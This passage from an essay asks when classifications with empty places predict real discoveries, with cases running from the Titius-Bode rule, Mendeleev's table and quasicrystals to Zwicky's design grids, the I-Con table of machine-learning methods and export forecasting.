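They also tried the method on the Solar System, which had inspired it. When they removed two planets, in every possible combination, the method restored exactly the right set 38% of the time. With three removed, it did so 29% of the time. Users of the predictions therefore knew in advance that the method usually failed this test.

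Huang and Bakos (2014), in *Testing the Titius-Bode law predictions for Kepler multi-planet systems*, searched Kepler's data for 97 of the predicted planets, in 56 systems, and found five. Kepler could not have detected all 97, since some would be too small and others would never pass in front of their star as seen from Earth. Huang and Bakos therefore estimated how many they should have found if every predicted planet existed.

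| Position of the predicted planet | Searched for | Expected to be visible | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between known planets | 41 | 10.7 | 3 |
| Beyond the outermost known planet | 56 | 4.2 | 2 |
| Total | 97 | 14.9 | 5 |

A different assumption about the sizes of small planets lowers the expected total to 10, still twice the number found. The clearest failure was in eight systems whose planets were already tightly packed but unevenly spaced. Bovaird and Lineweaver had predicted 20 more planets in these systems, of which about four should have been visible, but none was found. Predictions for gaps between known planets did no better than predictions for places beyond them, whereas all six of Mendeleev's predictions between known elements came true.

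The search also found one planet that nobody had predicted, so five of the six new planets were near predicted periods. That proportion is less impressive than it sounds because Huang and Bakos had looked harder at the predicted periods, checking them by eye even where the signal was weak.

Bovaird, Lineweaver and Jacobsen (2014), in *Using the Inclinations of Kepler Systems to Prioritize New Titius-Bode-Based Exoplanet Predictions*, replied that a 5% success rate was consistent with all the predicted planets existing. They listed two further matches and made 228 new predictions. They picked out the 77 that Kepler had the best chance of seeing and expected about 15% of those to be found. Their defence is partly reasonable, because astronomers knew little about how common planets smaller than the Earth are. But they also observed that such a rule seems to have no lower limit on the mass of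 what it can predict, since the original rule had predicted the asteroid belt. If so, a search that finds nothing can never count against the rule. Astronomers made this excuse possible in 1801, when they accepted Ceres as the missing planet.

A later test used planets that astronomers already knew. In *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation*, Lara, Cordero-Tercero and Allen (2020) fitted the relation to the first four planets found in each of 27 systems and checked whether the fit predicted the others. They counted 21 successes, or 78%. But they allowed errors of up to 32% in the period, so a planet counted as a match if its period was between 0.76 and 1.47 times the predicted one. The top of that range is 1.94 times the bottom, while in tightly packed systems each planet's period is often only about 1.5 times that of the next planet in. The ranges therefore overlap, and almost any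 planet would fall within at least one of them.

Lara and colleagues also required the predicted gaps to stay in the same places as they added planets to the fit, which made the test harder to pass. More than half of the 900 random systems they tested failed. Real planets do seem to be more regularly spaced than random ones.

A good fit alone is weak evidence of this. Krommydas and Scardigli (2023), in *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems*, found that 25 of 32 systems fitted such a rule with an *R*² of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. But their randomly generated systems averaged an *R*² of about 0.90. They sorted the planets in each system by period, and even random numbers fit a rising curve fairly well once they are sorted.

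### Animals in groups of five

Around 1820 the English naturalist William Sharp Macleay proposed that nature is arranged in fives. His system divided animals into five classes, each class into five orders, and each order into five families. He drew every set of five as a ring of touching circles. This "quinarian" system was popular for about three decades, according to the Linda Hall Library. When naturalists knew of fewer than five subgroups in a group, Macleay's followers expected someone to find the rest. Their rule for when a group was complete was as definite as Moseley's count of the elements.

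Hugh Strickland attacked every scheme of this sort in *On the true Method of discovering the Natural System*, a paper he read in Glasgow in 1840. He complained that the naturalists who devised them explained away gaps by calling the missing species extinct or unknown, and stretched or trimmed groups that were the wrong size. His examples came from a book on birds by William Swainson, one of Macleay's main allies. Swainson had moved the sea eagles from the eagle group to the goshawks, and Strickland cited this as a case of filling gaps in a group that had too few members with members from a group that had too many.

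Strickland also gave a reason not to expect any fixed number. Animals are suited to the places where they live, and those places are irregular. The tropics have many kinds of hummingbird because they have many kinds of flower. He thought the oxpeckers were a group of equal rank to the woodpeckers, but they had only one or two species because they ate only a few kinds of insect that live on the backs of oxen. He concluded that naturalists could no more work out which groups remained undiscovered than geographers could predict the rivers and islands of an unexplored region. He also said that the distances of the planets follow no known numerical law, although he was writing six years before the discovery of Neptune, when the Titius-Bode rule was still generally accepted.

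There were reasons to doubt the quinarian system before Strickland. In 1823 the botanist Adrian Haworth published a system that divided living things into twos, and other naturalists favoured threes, fours or sevens. If several numbers fit the same animals, the number probably comes from the person doing the sorting. Chemists could weigh calcium without deciding where it belonged in a table, but quinarians had no such independent measurement, because they had to draw the boundaries between groups before they could count them. Even Swainson and his fellow quinarian Nicholas Vigors quarrelled in 1825 over how to apply the system.

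Its defenders could always redraw a group or leave a gap open, so no single discovery refuted it. It lost support in the 1840s as Strickland and others pressed for more cautious methods. Darwin's theory of evolution later gave a better reason to abandon it, because lineages that split and die out have no tendency to form groups of five.

### Counting stamens and sorting galaxies

Some classifications could never predict much. In 1735 the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus published a system that sorted flowering plants mainly by their stamens, the male parts of the flower, and then by their pistils, the female parts. A beginner could place an unfamiliar plant by counting these parts, but close relatives could end up in different classes. Sage has two stamens and mint has four, so Linnaeus separated them and put sage in the same class as lilac and olive.

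Naturalists called such a system artificial. As *The strange inversion of natural classification* (2010) explains, they objected that it relied solely on the plants' sexual organs, while rivals such as Antoine Laurent de Jussieu and Michel Adanson used many characteristics. Using more characteristics makes it easier to predict the rest. A botanist who learns that a new plant belongs to the mint family can expect a square stem and leaves in opposite pairs, but one who learns only that it has two stamens can expect little else. No known plants had certain combinations of stamen and pistil numbers, but these gaps gave botanists no reason to look for plants that would fill them.

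Linnaeus knew that his system was artificial and offered it as an aid to teaching and fieldwork, according to *taxonomists and bad history*. Strickland thought that criticising a system whose author admits it is artificial would be as unfair as complaining that an alphabetical encyclopaedia separates related subjects. Gaps in such a system don't imply undiscovered things either, just as the lack of an encyclopaedia entry between "magnet" and "magpie" doesn't imply an undiscovered subject.

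The American astronomer Edwin Hubble's 1926 classification of galaxies caused more confusion. Hubble arranged galaxies by their shapes in photographs, in a sequence running from round to flattened ellipticals, which look like smooth ovals, and then from tightly to loosely wound spirals. Spirals with and without a bright central bar formed parallel branches. He called the ellipticals "early" and the loosely wound spirals "late", and many readers took this to mean that ellipticals turn into spirals. The physicist James Jeans had proposed a theory along those lines. Hubble warned in 1927 that the words referred only to positions in the sequence, but astronomers still use them and have to explain them to students.

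Later observations suggested the opposite order. Ellipticals consist mostly of old stars and form few new ones, and astronomers now think that many of them formed when spirals collided and merged. Although a careful reader in 1926 could not have known this, they could have noticed that Hubble had sorted photographs by shape without knowing the galaxies' ages, so the order of the shapes was no evidence of the order in which they developed.

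Hubble did use his sequence to predict one missing class successfully. In 1936 he added a class called S0 between the flattest ellipticals and the most tightly wound spirals, and described it as more or less hypothetical. Astronomers later identified many S0 galaxies, which have a disc but no spiral arms. The sequence helped him predict their shape from the shapes on either side, but gave him no way to work out their age, mass or origin.

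### A solid that the symmetry rules excluded

Mendeleev's table had no column for the noble gases, but chemists could add one without contradicting it. Crystallographers were more constrained, because they had a mathematical proof that certain crystals could not exist.

In an ordinary crystal the arrangement of atoms repeats at regular intervals, like the pattern on wallpaper, which limits the rotations that can leave it looking the same. In a flat pattern, repeating and combining two basic steps leads from any point to all the matching points. A rotation that preserves the pattern must turn each basic step into a whole-number combination of the two. These whole numbers form the rotation's two-by-two matrix, so the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries is also a whole number. For a rotation through an angle θ that sum is always 2 cos θ, so it can only be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, which correspond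 to a half, third, quarter, sixth and full turn. A fifth of a turn gives 2 cos 72° ≈ 0.618, so a repeating pattern can't have fivefold symmetry. The same limit holds in three dimensions, and crystallographers used it to sort all possible crystals into 32 symmetry classes, none of which includes a fivefold rotation.

On April 8, 1982, the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman examined a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese with an electron microscope at the US National Bureau of Standards. Electrons passing through a crystal form a pattern of sharp spots that reflects the crystal's symmetry. Shechtman saw sharp spots in rings of ten, which no repeating arrangement of atoms could produce.

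His colleagues sensibly objected that several ordinary crystals grown together at angles can imitate a forbidden symmetry. The chemist Linus Pauling defended an explanation of this kind for years. Shechtman's paper did not appear until November 1984. Further experiments ruled out that explanation, and Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. Physicists call these solids quasicrystals. Their atoms are ordered throughout the solid, but the arrangement never repeats exactly.

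The proof is correct, but it applies only to patterns that repeat, and crystallographers had assumed that every well-ordered solid must have one. There were reasons to doubt this before 1982. In the 1960s mathematicians found sets of tiles that can cover a plane only in patterns that never repeat, and in the 1970s Roger Penrose devised such tilings with fivefold symmetry. In 1981 the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt began working out whether atoms could form similar patterns. They published their theory in December 1984, and the pattern of spots they had calculated matched Shechtman's.

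Levine and Steinhardt had predicted a new kind of solid by dropping the assumption that defined every place in the classification, rather than by finding an empty place in it. In the 1990s crystallographers changed their definition of a crystal to include quasicrystals. Steinhardt and the Italian geologist Luca Bindi later led a ten-year search for a natural quasicrystal, and their team found tiny grains of one in a museum in Florence, in a sample labelled as another mineral.

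## What a classification needs in order to predict

The Titius-Bode rule, the quinarian system and the periodic table all had regular patterns with empty places, so patterns and gaps alone can't explain why some schemes led to discoveries. An arrangement with no chance of working, such as alphabetical order, makes it easier to see what else a scheme needs. When the London chemist John Newlands presented an early form of the periodic table to the Chemical Society in March 1866, a Professor Foster jokingly asked whether he had ever tried ordering the elements by their initial letters, according to the meeting report reprinted in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*.

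Foster's joke about alphabetical order can be tested on a list that Newlands published in 1864. It gives the atomic weights of 61 elements, nearly all those that chemists knew in 1869. Arranged alphabetically by English name in rows of eight, the elements leave three blanks after zirconium, as many as Mendeleev's most famous predictions. But rows of seven would leave two blanks and rows of ten would leave nine, so for this list the number of blanks depends only on the width of the grid.

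The grid also gives each element neighbours, so anyone can try Mendeleev's averaging on it. Selenium stands between ruthenium (104) and silicon (28), with oxygen (16) above it and thallium (203) below. Their weights average about 88, not far from Newlands's figure of 79.5 for selenium. But the neighbours of silicon, the next element, average 133, while silicon's own weight is 28. The selenium result is one of the occasional coincidences that Foster had warned any arrangement would produce. In German, silver (*Silber*) comes before silicon (*Silicium*), so translating the names would give selenium a different neighbour and a different predicted weight.

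### Four candidate conditions

Comparing the alphabetical grid with the historical schemes suggests that a predictive classification might need four things. The first is an ordering variable that people can measure without already knowing the features they want to predict. The second is a completeness rule. The third is a common cause for the members' features, and the fourth is a domain that doesn't change while people are mapping it. The table leaves out the fourth because elements, particles and planets all stayed the same.

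| Scheme | Independent ordering variable | Completeness rule | Common cause | Predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendeleev's table | yes, with a few elements out of order | no exact rule | yes | 8 of 15 |
| Elements by atomic number | yes | yes | yes | 7 of 7 |
| Family of ten particles | yes | yes | yes | 1 of 1 |
| Titius-Bode rule | partly; Mercury's place was chosen to fit | yes | only for rough spacing | 2 of 3 |
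| Quinarian system | no | yes | no | no fair test |
| Alphabetical grid | yes | no | no | none |

An independent ordering variable is useful but not enough. Alphabetical order gives every element a definite place, which a clerk could find without knowing any chemistry, but it doesn't predict new elements. Even a good variable like atomic weight can mislead, as Newlands's record shows. In 1863 he noticed that the weights of several metals in lithium's group equalled lithium's weight plus a multiple of potassium's. He therefore predicted another metal at 7 + 4 × 39 = 163, but no such metal exists. A year later he averaged the weights of silicon and tin to predict a missing relative at (28 + 118) / 2 = 73, which is close to germanium's actual weight. But his 1865 table of all the elements had no blanks, so it left no room for the element he had correctly predicted.

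A completeness rule makes predictions easier to count and test, but it doesn't make them true, as the quinarians' rule shows. Mendeleev had no exact rule, which limited him. Scerri and Worrall quote the French chemist Adolphe Wurtz, who pointed out in 1881 that cobalt and nickel have almost the same atomic weight. If chemists hadn't known about cobalt, no gap in the weights would have led them to look for it.

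The common cause best separates the successes from the failures. The charge of an atom's nucleus fixes how many electrons surround it, and the arrangement of the outer electrons largely determines which oxides the element forms and how it bonds. A chemist could therefore work out an element's other properties from its place in the periodic table. Similarly, the number of strange quarks in a particle affects its strangeness and its mass. No comparable cause makes animals come in groups of five. The Titius-Bode rule is an intermediate case, because the spacing of planets has a cause, but that cause doesn't fix their exact positions. To support a prediction, the cause has to produce the particular regularity that the prediction relies on.

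All of these cases had a stable domain, so we can't tell from them whether stability matters. It is included because a gap identified today is a poor guide if the causes behind the pattern change before anyone looks.

So the second premise, that identifiable properties explain the successful predictions, holds in a limited form. Six schemes are too few to prove a general law, and the judgement about common causes depends on physics that nobody knew in Mendeleev and Newlands' time.

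### Which features carry over to new cases

The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked in 1955 why some observations support conclusions about new cases and others do not. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, the next piece probably will too, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think the next man is.

Goodman showed that the difference isn't a matter of logic alone. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after that date, which would have to be blue to count as grue. Goodman advised trusting the terms that people have already used to make successful predictions. This favours "green" but helps little with a new classification, whose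 categories have no record yet.

Other philosophers look for the answer in the things being classified. A natural kind is a group whose members are alike because of how the world is, not just because somebody grouped them. Copper is a natural kind, unlike the group of all third sons. *Natural Kinds*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a realist view on which natural kinds support inferences about new cases because they follow real similarities and differences.

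Philosophers disagree about what makes a group a natural kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts accounts based on essences with accounts based on clusters of properties. An essence is a property, or set of properties, that all members have and nothing else has, such as atomic number 79 for gold. Richard Boyd thought that many kinds, including biological species, have no essence and are instead clusters of properties that some mechanism usually keeps together. Mammals usually have hair, produce milk and give birth to live young, because they inherited these traits from common ancestors. Predictions from a cluster are useful but can fail. The platypus, for example, has hair and produces milk but lays eggs.

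Boyd's account is more useful here because it sets a lower standard. A classification can support predictions if something makes its members' features occur together, even without an exact property like atomic number.

### Mendeleev did not know the cause

One objection is that Mendeleev made his predictions about forty years before anyone discovered the atomic nucleus. His contemporaries knew that an explanation was missing. In 1895 the physicist Arthur Rücker described the periodic law as an empirical law with "no dynamical foundation" and was willing to give it up if the evidence required.

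A classification can predict only if a common cause exists, but people can use the effects of that cause before they know what it is. Sailors could predict tides from the Moon long before Newton explained the connection. A chemist in 1871 who didn't know the cause still needed some other way to tell whether the periodic table had one.

In 1840, William Whewell proposed that a classification is natural if arranging things by one set of features gives the same groups as arranging them by another. A common cause should produce this agreement, because it affects many features at once. Linnaeus's plant system and the alphabetical grid both fail this test. Linnaeus's system counts stamens, which puts sage with lilac, while most other features put it with mint.

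Mendeleev's table did well on Whewell's test. The Royal Society gave Mendeleev its Davy Medal in 1882, and the citation, which Scerri and Worrall reprint, notes that similar elements occupied similar positions on curves of atomic volume and melting point. Atomic volume isn't fully independent evidence, because chemists calculated it from atomic weight, but they measured melting points separately. Astronomers couldn't check the Titius-Bode rule this way, because it concerned only each planet's distance from the Sun.

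### Whether predictions count for more

Another way to test a scheme is to wait and see whether its predictions come true. Philosophers disagree about how much a successful prediction adds to the evidence, and they have often argued over Mendeleev's periodic table. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, held that chemists doubted the table in 1871 and came to expect eka-silicon only after others had found gallium and scandium. By his count the table already covered 62 elements, so those discoveries raised the evidence only from 62 cases to 64. He argued that two more cases could hardly have changed chemists' minds so much unless it mattered that Mendeleev had predicted them.

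Maher explained this in the same way as the coin flips. Let *r* be the chance that Mendeleev's method is reliable and *d* the chance that a guess would be right. On the same all-or-nothing assumption, the chance that his next prediction will come true is

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *r* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.1. A chemist in 1871 should then give each prediction a 28% chance. After the discovery of gallium, *r* rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71, and the chance that the next prediction is right rises to 74%. After scandium, that chance rises to about 97%. If Mendeleev had known about both elements when he drew the table, *r* would have stayed at 0.2. Maher added that prediction has no advantage if people are already certain that the method is perfect or that it is guesswork.

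Scerri and Worrall looked for the change of mind that Maher described and found little sign of it. The Royal Society awarded the Davy Medal, Maher's main evidence, jointly to Mendeleev and Lothar Meyer, who had a very similar table but had predicted no new elements. The citation doesn't mention any new elements. The historian Stephen Brush had surveyed chemistry textbooks published between 1871 and 1890, and 33 of the 76 that discussed the periodic law left out the successful predictions.

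Scerri and Worrall also objected to giving so much importance to dates. Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium without knowing about Mendeleev's prediction, so he could have found it in 1868. They think it would be bizarre if gallium had then counted for much less. In their view, a fact that was already known is as good a test of a scheme as a new discovery, provided nobody used it to set some part of the scheme. By this standard, the Titius-Bode rule gets no credit for Mercury, because astronomers gave that planet a special value of *n* to make it fit.

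Argon was their main example. Lord Rayleigh and William Ramsay found that its molecules weighed about 40 units. From the speed of sound in the gas they inferred that each molecule was a single atom, so its atomic weight was also about 40, and the table had no place for it. They considered whether argon might be a mixture of 93.3% of an element weighing 37 and 6.7% of one weighing 82. The weighted average is 40, and both elements would have fitted into the table. But Rayleigh and Ramsay had chosen the percentages to give that result, no other evidence supported them, and chemists didn't take up the idea.

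Scerri and Worrall argue that adding a new column for argon wasn't arbitrary in the same way, because the column also had to hold the other noble gases, each with a weight between those of its neighbours. Ramsay also used the column to predict in 1897 that there was another gas with a weight of about 20, and he and Morris Travers found neon the next year. Argon itself didn't fit perfectly, because its measured weight of 39.9 is slightly more than the 39.1 of potassium, which comes after it. Mendeleev's 1904 table listed argon's weight as 38.

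Schindler (2014), in *Novelty, coherence, and Mendeleev's periodic table*, agrees that the medal and the textbook counts don't show that predictions were decisive. He points instead to Mendeleev's corrections of accepted measurements. Mendeleev had predicted a density of about 6 g/cm³ for gallium, but Lecoq de Boisbaudran first measured it as 4.7. After learning of the prediction, Lecoq de Boisbaudran found that sodium had contaminated his sample, and a purer one gave 5.935. Mendeleev also changed beryllium's atomic weight from about 14 to about 9, and he considered the later confirmation as important as the discovery of scandium.

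Schindler counts such corrections as predictions because nobody knew whether they were right when Mendeleev made them. He argues that chemists first took the table seriously because it related all the elements to one ordering variable, atomic weight, and that the successful corrections and new elements then showed that this unity was real. His argument relies partly on Mendeleev's own account of his success, which was not neutral. Some corrections also failed. For example, Mendeleev put the atomic weight of tellurium at about 125, but it is about 128.

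The two sides are closer than they seem, since Scerri and Worrall also think the corrections were important. A variation on Maher's coin story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Marc Lange, helps explain why dates seem to matter. Suppose the first 99 flips alternate between tails and heads. Someone who only watched them is about as credible on the hundredth flip as someone who predicted all 99, because the pattern is itself evidence that something connects the flips. A record of predictions adds most when observers can't yet tell whether the facts belong together.

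Scerri and Worrall seem right that the date of a discovery has no value in itself. But outsiders often can't tell whether the maker of a scheme adjusted it to fit known facts, and a prediction published beforehand removes that doubt. A record of such predictions is reliable only if it includes the failures. A chemist who applied Maher's formula in 1886, after three famous successes, would have been almost certain of Mendeleev's next prediction, yet seven of his fifteen predictions were wrong.

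### A fossil found where it was expected

The discovery of the fossil fish *Tiktaalik* is a harder case for the four conditions, because palaeontologists predicted it without a table. Collectors had found fish with sturdy, fleshy fins in rocks about 380 million years old, and animals with limbs and toes in rocks about 365 million years old. If the limbed animals descended from such fish, intermediate forms must have existed. Neil Shubin, Ted Daeschler and their colleagues therefore looked for exposed rocks of intermediate age that had formed in shallow streams, where they thought the transition had happened. A geological map led them to the Canadian Arctic.

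They began searching in 1999, in rocks formed in water that was too deep, and later moved east to Ellesmere Island. In 2004 they found *Tiktaalik* there, in rocks about 375 million years old. It had scales, gills and fins like a fish, but also a flat head, a neck and wrist-like bones inside its fins.

The search had an independent ordering variable, because geologists can date rocks without looking at the animals in them. It also had a common cause, since descent explains why an intermediate animal should have a mixture of features. The team had no completeness rule, because a family tree doesn't show how many intermediate species there were, but they didn't need one to predict that such an animal existed and roughly what it was like.

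In 2010 Grzegorz Niedźwiedzki and colleagues reported footprints from a Polish quarry, which they attributed to four-limbed animals. They dated the prints to about 18 million years before the oldest known skeletons of such animals and about 10 million years before the earliest known fish of *Tiktaalik*'s type. Some palaeontologists doubt that limbed animals made the prints. If they did, *Tiktaalik* was a late survivor of an earlier stage, and its discoverers had searched in rocks too young to record the transition itself.

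The prediction about anatomy would still be correct, because fins came before limbs in the line of descent. But older forms can live on beside newer ones, so a family tree can't show which of two fossils will be older. The team estimated the timing from the fossils that collectors had happened to find, and they succeeded partly because this type of fish survived for so long.

### Counting minerals without a table

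The Carbon Mineral Challenge shows that people can estimate how many things are missing without knowing where any of them belong. The Deep Carbon Observatory, an international research programme, launched it in 2015 to encourage scientists and collectors to look for new carbon minerals. Mineralogists then knew of 403. Robert Hazen, Daniel Hummer and colleagues estimated that the Earth has at least 548, leaving at least 145 to find.

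Their estimate came from 82,922 records of which carbon minerals people had found at which places. A few minerals turn up almost everywhere, but many are known from only one or two places, and a large number of such rarities suggests that collectors have missed others. Ecologists use the same reasoning. One simple formula, from the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the smallest likely number of unseen species as

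(species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice).

A birdwatcher who has seen 12 species once and 6 species twice should expect at least 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 more species. Hazen and Hummer's team used a similar principle, but fitted a more elaborate statistical model to the whole range from common to rare minerals.

This method needs neither an ordering variable nor a completeness rule, but its predictions are much less detailed than Mendeleev's. The team repeated the calculation for smaller groups and estimated that about 129 of the missing minerals contain oxygen and 118 contain hydrogen. To suggest particular minerals, they had to use other knowledge, such as which carbon compounds chemists had made in laboratories. The method also assumes that future collectors will search much as past ones did. A new instrument that can identify tiny grains could reveal many minerals that could not have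 been predicted from the old records.

People had found about thirty new carbon minerals by the time the challenge ended in 2019, but this is weak evidence for the estimate of 145. Mineralogists were already approving roughly a hundred new minerals of all kinds each year, and about one known mineral in twelve contained carbon, so they would probably have found about thirty in that time anyway. Thirty discoveries would also be consistent with a true total of 100 or 500 missing minerals.

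## Maps of things people make

AI capabilities depend partly on what developers train models to do. In this respect they are like engines, algorithms and export industries, which people have to decide to build. Undiscovered minerals and most undiscovered elements, by contrast, exist whether or not anyone looks for them. Segrè and Perrier could study technetium only because an accelerator had produced it, but nobody could choose its chemical properties.

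The Swiss-American astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky worked on both astronomy and machines. In astronomy, he tended to assume that if something was possible, it existed somewhere and astronomers should look for it. He couldn't assume this about machines. In 1943 he proposed "terrajet" engines to drive vehicles through solid ground. He later remarked that nobody else seemed to have seriously considered such vehicles, so their absence is weak evidence that they are impossible.

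### Every combination of parts

Zwicky looked for unbuilt machines using morphological analysis. An inventor lists the parameters of a device and the options for each, then examines every combination. Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, illustrates this with a grid for converting energy. Its three parameters are the forms in which energy arrives, travels and is stored. Each form can be kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. Kinetic–electrical–chemical could be a hydroelectric plant charging a battery, and chemical–thermal–kinetic could be a combustion engine spinning a flywheel.

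During the Second World War, Zwicky applied the method to jet engines. Motte and Bjärnemo's *Dealing with the combinatorial explosion of the morphological matrix* (2013) reports that this work led to 16 patents. It also describes a study of pumps for raising water from wells, in which the grid reproduced designs patented over the previous hundred years, along with some that weren't in the patent literature.

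These results are less impressive as predictions than they sound, because a grid with every combination of the known parts will include most of the good designs but also a great many bad ones. The number of combinations is the product of the numbers of options for each part, so it grows quickly as parts are added. An appendix to the National Research Council's *Securing the Future of U.S. Air Transportation* (2003) applies a version of Zwicky's grid to aircraft engines.

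| Step | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 10 power sources, each running continuously or in pulses | 20 |
| Remove the physically impossible ones | 12 |
| Add 3 ways of raising the pressure | 36 |
| Add 5 ways of releasing energy | 180 |
| Remove 3 of those ways, which release too little power | 72 |
| Add 8 ways of producing thrust, where they fit | 204 |

The committee thought only a very few engines deserved more than passing attention. One of them, a jet engine that also burns fuel inside its turbine, wasn't among the 204. The grid was based on the assumption that no heat enters the gas while it expands, which rules out burning fuel in the turbine. The committee noticed the design only when it relaxed that assumption, much as Levine and Steinhardt had found quasicrystals by giving up the rule that crystals must repeat.

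The usual way to shorten an overlong list is to compare the options in pairs and strike out every combination that contains a contradictory pair. Ritchey says that this typically removes at least 99% of the combinations, and that a grid of 50,000 needs only about 500 comparisons. That can still leave as many as 500 designs, and the comparisons show only that their parts don't contradict each other. Motte and Bjärnemo found that such shortcuts generally leave too many designs for engineers to examine by hand, and that striking out incompatible pairs can discard good designs, because an extra component might make the two parts work together.

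The grid also does not rank the designs that remain. An engineer would need to know about costs, materials and demand to rank them, and the grid contains none of these. Zwicky left that judgement to the inventor. The last of his five steps, which Ritchey quotes, is to select the most suitable solutions and put them into practice if the means are available.

The method seems to help inventors. Motte and Bjärnemo describe an experiment in which 24 engineers tackled 18 technical problems using four methods. Morphological analysis gave them the fewest useful ideas, but they judged 69% of its ideas useful, compared with 41% for brainstorming. That is a good reason for designers to use it, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict which of the 204 engines somebody will build.

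### An empty cell in a table of algorithms

A recent map of machine-learning methods has a stronger structure than Zwicky's grids, because a single equation connects its entries. Alshammari, Hershey and colleagues (2025), in *I-Con*, arranged more than twenty methods in what they called a "periodic" table. All of these methods learn which data points belong together. For each point *i*, the training data give a probability *p*(*j*|*i*) that point *j* is its neighbour, and the model's own representation gives another probability, *q*(*j*|*i*). Training brings the two closer by reducing the average over all points of

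Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) × log[*p*(*j*|*i*) / *q*(*j*|*i*)].

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Each column of the table is a way of choosing *p*. Two photographs might count as neighbours because they look alike, because they share a label, or because a program made both by cropping or recolouring one original. Each row is a way of choosing *q*. A model might represent photographs as points in space and treat nearby points as neighbours, or sort them into clusters and treat those in the same cluster as neighbours.

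K-means, a clustering method from 1967, is in the row for clusters. SimCLR, a 2020 method that learns from altered copies of images, is in the column for altered copies. The cell where that row and column meet was empty until Alshammari and colleagues filled it with a method designed to put altered copies of an image into the same cluster.

The researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used three sizes of an existing image model to turn the photographs into numbers, which the program sorted into groups without seeing any labels. They then matched the groups to classes in the way that gave the highest score, which was the percentage of photographs in the right group.

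| Method | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 51.8 | 52.3 | 53.4 |
| TEMI, the previous best | 56.8 | 58.6 | not reported |
| New method, plain version | 55.5 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| New method, full version | 57.8 | 64.8 | 67.5 |

The plain version did worse than TEMI on the small model. The full version beat TEMI by about 1 percentage point on the small model and 6 on the medium one. The paper's headline figure is an 8% improvement, which doesn't follow from these scores. The full version added several techniques, including one from contrastive learning (SimCLR's family of methods) that gives every pair of images a small chance of being neighbours. The table was also useful here, because its shared equation made it easier to see that this technique could work for clustering.

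According to MIT News' *“Periodic table of machine learning” could fuel AI discovery*, the table's empty spaces "predict where algorithms should exist". Microsoft's *Information Contrastive Learning (I-Con)*, a web page about the project, claims only that the missing methods "plausibly could" exist. The weaker claim is the right one. A researcher can put almost any row and column into the equation and get some method, so a prediction that the method exists could hardly fail. Whether the method is any good is uncertain. Mendeleev published a predicted density for eka-silicon before anyone had a sample, but the I-Con table gave no predicted accuracy for the missing method, so the researchers had to build it to find out.

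The table also lacked a dimension for how the difference between *p* and *q* is measured. Every method in it used KL divergence, and several of the same researchers asked what would happen if they replaced it with another measure. One alternative is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a photograph has two equally likely neighbours and the model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The KL divergence is 0.51 and the total variation is 0.40. If the probabilities move to 99% and 1%, the KL divergence triples to 1.61, while the total variation rises only to 0.49. In *Beyond I-Con*, Shone, Li and colleagues (2025) suspect that KL's heavy penalty for such errors makes models crowd different groups together.

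They tried total variation with another clustering method from the same framework. This combination scored 65.1 on the medium model and 68.4 on the large one, slightly better than the method that had filled the gap, but only 55.9 on the small model. Anyone who searched only the empty cells of the original table would have missed it.

### What a country will export next

Economists have a map that ranks the products a country could start making next. In *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007) assumed that products need particular inputs, such as skills, machinery, institutions and infrastructure, and that a country with most of the inputs for a product should find it easier to start making it. Nobody has a full list of the inputs for every product, so they looked at which products countries export together to infer which ones share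 inputs.

They counted a country as an effective exporter of a product if the product made up a larger share of its exports than of world exports. The proximity of two products, *i* and *j*, is the lower of two conditional probabilities:

proximity = min{P(exports *i* | exports *j*), P(exports *j* | exports *i*)}.

Suppose 10 countries export wine, 20 export grapes and 8 export both. Then 80% of the wine exporters also export grapes, but only 40% of the grape exporters also export wine. The proximity is the lower figure, 0.4. Using the lower figure stops a rare product from seeming close to a common one just because nearly every country exports the common one.

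Hidalgo and colleagues calculated this for every pair among 775 products. They also measured how much of a product's neighbourhood a country already occupied, by adding up the product's proximities to the country's current exports and dividing by the sum of its proximities to all products. For 79% of products, this figure was higher on average in the countries that took up the product between 1990 and 1995 than in those that didn't. The chance of taking up a product within five years was almost zero if the closest existing export had a proximity of 0.1, and about 15% if it had a proximity of 0.8.

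Countries therefore tend to move to related products. A forecaster also needs to know whether the map predicts better than a simpler method, but for many years researchers mostly used the map to explain past changes instead of testing its forecasts. In *Relatedness in the Era of Machine Learning*, Tacchella, Zaccaria and colleagues (2021) tested it on about 5,000 products and 169 countries. They built the map without data from the countries they were forecasting, then predicted which products those countries would newly export five years later. The simpler method ranked products by how much of each the country already exported relative to the world average, even if that was very little.

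Among the 1,000 predictions that each method ranked highest, the simple rule was right more than twice as often as the product space. By that measure, the product space was only slightly better than a version whose proximities Tacchella and colleagues had scrambled at random. The scrambled version did fairly well because countries with many exports tend to add more, and such countries get high scores on any map. When the researchers ranked products within each country separately, the product space did much better than the scrambled version but still didn't beat the simple rule.

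Tacchella and colleagues blame the way the map estimates shared inputs, and they have good evidence. With 5,000 products there are about 12.5 million pairs, and data from 169 countries are too few to show which of those pairs go together by chance. Machine-learning models that look at combinations of many products at once made forecasts up to 3.5 times as good as the product space's and clearly better than the simple rule's. The researchers also turned such a model's predictions back into a map of distances between products, and this map did better than the simple rule too.

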